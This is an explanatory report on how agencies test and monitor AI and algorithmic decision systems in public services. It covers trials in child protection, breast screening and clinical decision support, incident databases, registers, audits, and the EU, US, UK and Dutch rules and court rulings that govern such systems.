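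A silent trial avoids this problem because the model uses only the data available at the time. HMRC could have run its flight-data match silently for a few weeks in 2025 and looked up a sample of the flagged claimants in the payroll records. It would probably have found many people still working in Britain before it stopped anyone's child benefit. In a hospital, hiding the output raises an ethical problem because the model may correctly flag a patient whom staff have missed, so researchers have to decide beforehand when they will step in.

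Real users reveal another kind of fault. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults that Penda found during development and that a test on completed notes would have missed. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt awkward about changing them. In another version, closing one warning made the software check the notes again before the clinician had finished writing, which set off another warning.

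A live pilot tests the whole process, but it can harm people. HMRC's trial stopped many eligible people's payments, and the agency still considered it a success. To set a stopping rule, an agency has to decide before the pilot how much harm would be too much. Even with a stopping rule, a pilot without a comparison group can't show what would have happened without the system, as Amsterdam discovered with Smart Check.

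### Three randomised trials

The Dane County trial randomized which hearings would use a bail score. An agency that plans to introduce a system everywhere can instead introduce it in its offices in random order, and compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting for it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a child-protection score in a Colorado county. Like Allegheny's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and uses past records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months, the software showed them the scores for a randomly chosen half of families and hid the rest. The trial included 4,681 children, and the researchers counted their later hospital visits across the state.

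Visits involving an injury fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13, a drop of 21%. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit just meets that standard, at 4.6%. The researchers had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the way they combined them. All six measures improved, so this is promising evidence that the score protected children, but another trial is needed to confirm it.

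The staff did not investigate more families or simply pick the ones with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the score alone would have worked less well. Staff who saw the scores also investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, with no detectable rise in harm, though only 170 Black children took part.

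The choice of outcome mattered because the trial found no significant change in repeat reports to the agency or in removals to foster care. Researchers relying only on the agency's records would have concluded that the score had no effect. The half of families whose scores stayed hidden also served as a silent trial, and in that group, families with higher scores had more hospital visits.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas, and only scans that scored 10 got a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The number of cancers found at screening comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization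 on cancer screening*, an expert panel's review:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which is a clear benefit for a screening service because there were no more false alarms and no meaningful rise in missed cancers. The trial was designed to show that the number of cancers found between screenings was at most 20% higher with AI. The result met that standard, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, but it did not show that AI reduced the number.

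The higher detection rate is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because finding more harmless cancers also raises it. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at or between screenings. If the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had all been harmless growths that would never have caused symptoms, and the number appearing between screenings had stayed at 1.76, the rate would still have risen from 74% to 78% without benefiting anyone. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would settle whether it is.

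Two large studies have tested Penda's assistant, AI Consult. In the first, which covered 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o. Independent doctors judged the errors from the clinicians' notes, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

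The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

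Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. That would be a good score in a model test, but patients did not measurably benefit. One reason may be that about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure anyway. Another is that clinicians ignored 23% of those warnings and followed most of the others only in part.

The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harm. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. A trial that large takes time, and GPT-4o is already well behind the best models of late 2026.

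### After launch

A trial result applies to the version used in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a breast-screening model on Norwegian scans. The older version, used in the MASAI trial, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. But for cancers that appeared between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. Updating the software changes which scans get a second reader, so clinics should keep counting missed cancers after an update.

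Monitoring figures can be hard to interpret without a comparison group. During the first Penda study, the share of visits that triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned which words in the notes prevented warnings. To find out, Penda would have to check something other than the notes, such as a sample of recorded consultations.

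### When accurate predictions bring no benefit

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a model to score public school pupils on their risk of dropping out. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and the size of the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that it ranked pupils well. About 97% of those it rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high risk.

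The researchers tested whether the ratings helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for high risk, who were nearly alike except for the label. Being labelled high risk seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% drop to a 12% rise, so the true effect may have been zero. The method also gives little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off. An earlier randomised trial of similar warning systems in 73 schools found that after a year slightly fewer pupils were often absent, but it found no change in suspensions or low grades.

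The most obvious explanation is that a prediction helps only if somebody can do something useful with it. Wisconsin advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but Liu and colleagues note that the state did not prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The researchers therefore could not tell whether schools lacked effective help or had it but did not offer it.

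A model's output may also be something staff already know. Most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's first model flagged at Michigan were already getting prompt treatment. In Colorado, social workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so it probably helped by saving them time.

Sometimes a simpler rule does just as well. Perdomo and colleagues found that Wisconsin could have chosen which pupils to help equally well by looking only at their schools and districts, because pupils at the same school had fairly similar chances of dropping out. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts. Before Penda used any AI, simple reminders in its records system, along with other improvements, raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

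Finally, the people at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose tutoring cuts one pupil's risk of dropping out from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 15%. An agency that ranks pupils by risk would tutor the first, although tutoring would reduce the second pupil's risk by three times as much. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues that agencies should instead predict what would happen under each possible decision. Such predictions would also give the public a reason for the choice, but they require good evidence about the effects of the help.

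Better predictions also compete for money with more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out which helps more. Imagine an employment service that wants to find the neediest fifth of jobseekers and has enough staff to see a fifth of everyone. Its model explains 25% of the variation in how people fare. Putting these figures into the paper's formula gives:

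| | Share of the neediest fifth that staff see |
|---|---|
| Current model, staff see 20% of people | 44% |
| Better model that explains 45% of the variation | 54% |
| Current model, staff see 40% of people | 69% |

Doubling the number of people seen helps more than twice as much as the better model, so it is the better choice unless it costs more than about twice as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found, in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, that extra capacity usually helped more than extra accuracy. Better prediction helps most when the current model is either nearly useless or nearly perfect. The formula assumes that seeing someone who is not in need does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a fraud investigation.

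### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers think that agencies should not build most of these models. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future, and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers COMPAS and the Allegheny score, but not fixed rules such as Robodebt's or software that predicts where crime will happen.

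One paper describes a hypothetical state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, but families start moving to neighbourhoods that lower their teenagers' predicted risk, and teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why. The paper argues that most real uses of such predictions are no better and that people have merely got used to them.

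Wang and colleagues base their argument on seven flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may be a poor proxy, and the training data may not match the people the system will judge. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. Technical fixes cannot remove unfairness between groups, a proper appeals process uses up the savings from the system, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight prominent systems they examined. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

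One reply, from economists led by Jon Kleinberg, is that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they have found no public decision this simple, because an agency also has to know whether its help works. Another reply, from Johnson and Zhang, is that the alternatives are bad too, because legislators often write crude eligibility rules and never test them. But agencies could test their rules, and a simple formula is often about as accurate as machine learning.

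The Colorado trial provides the best counterevidence. Its score closely resembles Allegheny's, one of the eight systems, and has some of the same flaws. For example, it predicts foster care as a proxy for harm and was trained on past decisions that may have been biased. Yet children seem to have been safer when staff could see the score. The seven flaws are therefore good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not prove that a system does more harm than good.

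This reply is limited because the Colorado staff were free to ignore the score, and Wang and colleagues say their argument applies less strongly when a prediction is only one of several things a person considers. The trial also supports their view of who should provide the evidence, since it is the kind of study they would want before a county relied on such a score.

### Proposals for a science of evaluation

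Several groups want to turn these scattered methods into a discipline. A starting point is validity, which psychologists use to mean whether a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns this concept into questions for an agency to discuss before it builds a model. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for measures that reflect real use, regular revision of those measures, and permanent institutions to carry out the work, as in aviation and medicine.

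Legara and colleagues suggest sorting an institution's shortcomings by what each should stop it from doing, and they deliberately set no scores or cut-offs. A lack of legal basis for sharing data might rule out a launch, while a shortage of trained staff might only limit the agency to a small pilot.

Much less evaluation has been carried out than proposed. NIST's ARIA programme has tried its three levels of testing, but none of its example results concerns someone who depends on a public service, and the programme has not yet followed anyone long enough to count injuries or lost income. The studies that did measure such outcomes, in Colorado, Sweden and Kenya, used randomised trials, a method much older than the AI they tested. The main obstacles for agencies are a lack of money, time and willingness to run such trials.

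### Who chooses the outcomes?

HMRC did not track how long eligible families went without money. Claimants would probably have wanted it to track this, and officials may be bad at guessing what claimants want.

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK. Participants chose between waiting for a human to decide a benefit claim (eight weeks, for example) and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Many would accept slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were much more reluctant. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at guessing the other group's views. Telling people they could appeal to a human made little difference.

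The choices were hypothetical, and someone who urgently needs money might choose speed. But an agency can't rely on average public opinion, because only about a fifth of the US participants received benefits, and an average of their answers would mostly reflect people the system would never assess. An agency should ask claimants which outcomes to measure, and how much of each harm they would tolerate, before it collects any results.

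### A pilot for a fraud flag

Suppose a benefits office expects 20,000 new claims over six months. Its caseworkers currently choose 7% of claims for investigation, and half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The office wants to know whether a model would choose better. All the figures are invented.

The office randomly splits the claims into two groups of 10,000. Caseworkers choose 700 claims to investigate from one group, and the model chooses 700 from the other by taking the highest-scoring 7% each week. The same investigators handle both groups and don't know whether a caseworker or the model chose each case. The office uses the staff, letters and data it plans to use in the full service, because HMRC changed all three after its trial. Payments continue until an investigator reaches a decision.

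After consulting claimants, the office decides to count how many eligible people it investigates, how many hours they spend proving their case, how many wrongly lose money and how many win on appeal. It reports these figures separately for different groups. It also records how much overpayment it finds and what the investigations cost. If someone does not reply to a letter, the office tries other ways of reaching them and reports the case separately instead of counting it as fraud.

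Under the stopping rule, the model immediately stops choosing cases if the pilot leaves any eligible person without payment for more than two weeks. The office also pauses after the model's first 100 cases to wait for the results, and the pilot ends if at least 62 of those investigations find nothing wrong. A model as good as the caseworkers, whose investigations find nothing wrong in 50 cases out of 100 on average, would fail this check about 1% of the time. A model whose investigations found nothing wrong 70% of the time would fail it about 97% of the time. Without the pause, the office would open many more investigations before it learned that the model was bad. Someone outside the project team has the power to enforce the rule.

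If the pilot runs to the end, the results might look like this:

| | Caseworkers choose | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 700 | 700 |
| Eligible people investigated | 350 | 280 |
| Average hours each spends proving their case | 4 | 6 |
| Total hours | 1,400 | 1,680 |

The difference between 350 and 280 is unlikely to be due to chance. Like Smart Check's pilot, this one is less reliable for comparing men with women or other groups. It also provides little evidence about missed fraud. The office could use records it already holds to check 300 randomly chosen claims that the model did not flag. But if it found six overpayments, the true share could be between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

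In this example the model wrongly flags fewer people but takes up more of eligible claimants' time overall, perhaps because investigators who start from a score have no specific question to ask, so they ask for everything. The office and the claimants should agree before the pilot starts whether this result would count as a success, because afterwards each side could pick the figure that suits it.

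## How common are these harms, and who has to look for them?

An agency can use a pilot to find out how often its own system harms people, but nobody can give that figure for public services as a whole. A harm rate is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, and for most systems both numbers are missing. The National Audit Office could calculate a rate for the British child benefit scheme because HMRC had recorded every payment it stopped. Few agencies have published such a figure, so researchers often rely on databases of press reports.

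### What the incident databases count

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database sources, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which someone alleges harm or near harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors do not decide whether each allegation is true. For example, the summary of the UnitedHealth case in the database's listing *AI-enabled decision support systems* repeats the lawsuit's 90% error rate, which describes only the denials that patients appealed.

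The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Each day, language models sort about 1,000 clusters of news stories about AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The monitor probably captures only some cases, and the OECD does not verify the stories, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so a long scandal can be counted several times.

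By mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data-centre parts, neither of which had harmed anyone yet. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm, combined them with two other databases and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, in private companies as well as public services.

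Even a clean count of reported incidents does not show how common harm is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose the press reports five wrongful arrests after face matches one year and ten the next, while police face searches rise from 100,000 to 400,000. The risk per search has halved if journalists found the same share of cases in both years, but it has not changed if they found half as large a share in the second year.

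A case reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI, keeps a record and tells a reporter, and the database then picks up the story. If half the cases made it through each of these five steps, about 3% would reach the database. Dramatic events with an English-speaking victim have the best chance. If a claimant loses money and never learns that software selected them, the case is lost at the second step. The databases also leave out successes, so they cannot show whether a system does more harm than the staff it replaced.

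The choices of a few people also affect the totals. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of their submissions come from English-language sources. From May to July 2026 the database added 148 incidents. At least 15 were from Kosovo, because an editor had decided to search the local press there. Only eight of the 148 were grouped under public-sector power and civil rights. One of these concerned wrongful bans by a private chat platform, and another was the 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat such groupings as measures of frequency.

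The number of incidents also doesn't measure how many people each one affected. The database has one entry for a single wrongful arrest in Detroit and one for complaints about ShotSpotter in at least seven cities. Robodebt, with about 433,000 victims, could also count as one incident.

The databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong. They can also give a rough minimum count of some harms, though that minimum is less reliable when it includes unproven allegations. They are better at showing what the press pays attention to, which the OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks.

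Organisations seldom report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Government agencies do not have to file such reports.

### Registers and audits

Incident counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many systems are in use. Researchers compiled a list of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, but this is a minimum, and they could find little about who ran each system or whether it was still operating.

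The Netherlands, the UK and the US federal government publish registers. The Netherlands Court of Audit checked the Dutch register in *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee checked the UK's in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), and the US Government Accountability Office checked the US one in a 2023 review of federal AI.

| | Netherlands | UK | US federal government |
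|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to publish | Nobody, when the auditors checked | Central departments and some of their agencies | Federal agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence |
| What the check found | Agencies reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of them in the register | 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after publication became mandatory | 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses gave incomplete or inaccurate data |

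Only the Dutch check measured what share of systems was missing from the register, because the auditors asked 70 organisations directly what they used. The American list, published in December 2024, is by far the longest, with more than 1,700 uses, but it leaves out states, cities and local police. It would therefore not include the systems in Michigan, Arkansas and Allegheny County, or the face searches behind most of the known wrongful arrests. British police forces and councils do not have to publish records either. All three registers have probably improved since these checks.

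A register also contains only what the agency chose to write. In its entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam described the model as fairer than the existing process, but the pilot did not support this claim.

Published audits are much rarer than registered systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 in ten years, or about 10 to 15 by a stricter definition. Three of these examined commercial face or speech software in India rather than a government's own system. The figures of 20 and 234 can't be combined into an audit rate, because they cover different regions and different kinds of systems.

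The paper comes from Eticas, which sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the auditors' professional association, so both have an interest in showing a shortage. The count also misses unpublished work. Eticas completed three audits of Latin American systems, but the institutions that commissioned them released only one. The child-welfare audit is one of the two they did not release. Amnesty International could not get access to Samagra Vedika to audit it. An unpublished audit may still lead an agency to fix its system, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

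Richer countries have more auditors. A British government study in 2024 identified 524 firms selling AI assurance, though this figure doesn't measure how many public systems they have examined.

### Who has to test or disclose?

The European Union's AI Act imposes some of the broadest duties. It treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who can get essential benefits, and also covers many uses in policing and health care. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) points out that a charity using similar software on its own caseload falls under the benefits rule only if it acts for a public authority.

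The Act divides the work between the supplier and the agency. The supplier has to manage risks, test the product and document its accuracy, which mostly means testing the model. The agency has to monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Before first using the system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe how staff will use the system, whom it could harm and how, and what the agency will do if that happens, including how people can complain.

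The European duty covers the whole system on paper. But the assessment is a forecast, and an agency could describe its complaints process without measuring how long people wait for an answer. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a European equivalent of Robodebt or MiDAS.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act will also require suppliers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine those reports or publish them, so researchers may still have to rely on the press.

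US federal rules come closer to requiring system-level evaluation. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice. They must also assess its impact, keep monitoring it and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. However, each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, its chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the rules do not bind states or cities.

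Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. The record covers the data, the model, the role of staff and the known risks. The standard does not require testing, so a department can publish a complete record of a tool that it has barely tested.

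### The SyRI judgment

Courts have sometimes stopped systems that nobody was required to test. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) to look for welfare fraud by linking records from bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities, and the law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data. A foundation replaced people's names with codes, compared their records with a risk model, then restored the identities of suspicious cases and sent them to the welfare ministry. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as owning several garages and vehicles, but would not disclose the model even to parliament because it feared fraudsters would learn to avoid detection.

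Six organisations and two well-known writers sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the court's reasoning. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it found the law too opaque for anyone to verify that such a large intrusion was necessary. The law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The court also saw a danger of bias against poor people and migrants, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

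European data protection law required an assessment of risks to people's data in some cases. The government had made one for the SyRI law as a whole, but not for the individual projects, of which there seem to have been only five. The court found its reasons for not assessing each project unconvincing.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI, which had apparently never found much fraud. The judgment protected people without anyone having to prove how often the system was wrong, which outsiders could not have done, so the error rate remained unknown. The judgment also has limited force against other systems, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a similar but more transparent system might survive a legal challenge.

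In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex.

### How much should the law require?

One argument for lighter duties is that delaying a system can harm the people it would have helped. If the Colorado trial's results are right, children were safer when social workers could see the risk score, so a county that waits years for proof may leave some children in danger. Most councils also cannot afford large trials. The European Commission postponed the AI Act's duties for a practical reason: the technical standards for meeting them were not ready.

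Duties can also produce uninformative paperwork. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that American companies' cybersecurity warnings once gave some indication of which companies would later suffer a breach. In 2011 the securities regulator issued guidance on disclosing such risks. Companies then began to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure, and the link with later breaches weakened.

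The case for stronger duties is that agencies keep the savings when they skip a test, while claimants suffer most of the harm from their mistakes. Publicity can change this. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite findings that American mines had fewer injuries after the law required their operators to include safety records in reports to investors, and that AI suppliers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups after an outside audit published those gaps. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that their own audits needed only small teams and modest budgets, but they give no figures, and they had several hundred earlier audits and assessments to learn from.

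Compliance has often been poor. The Dutch auditors found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers did so. That figure is uncertain because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

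Cost is a strong objection to requiring a trial for every tool, but a much weaker one to a small check before an agency stops anyone's money. If an official needed an hour per case, checking 300 flagged claimants would take 300 hours. By comparison, HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from people in the child benefit scheme, which would have taken about 3,750 hours at ten minutes each. Agencies could also publish how many people each system flags, how many of those flags prove wrong and how long corrections take. These figures would miss people whom the system wrongly passed over, but they would show the public how often each system harms people by wrongly flagging them.
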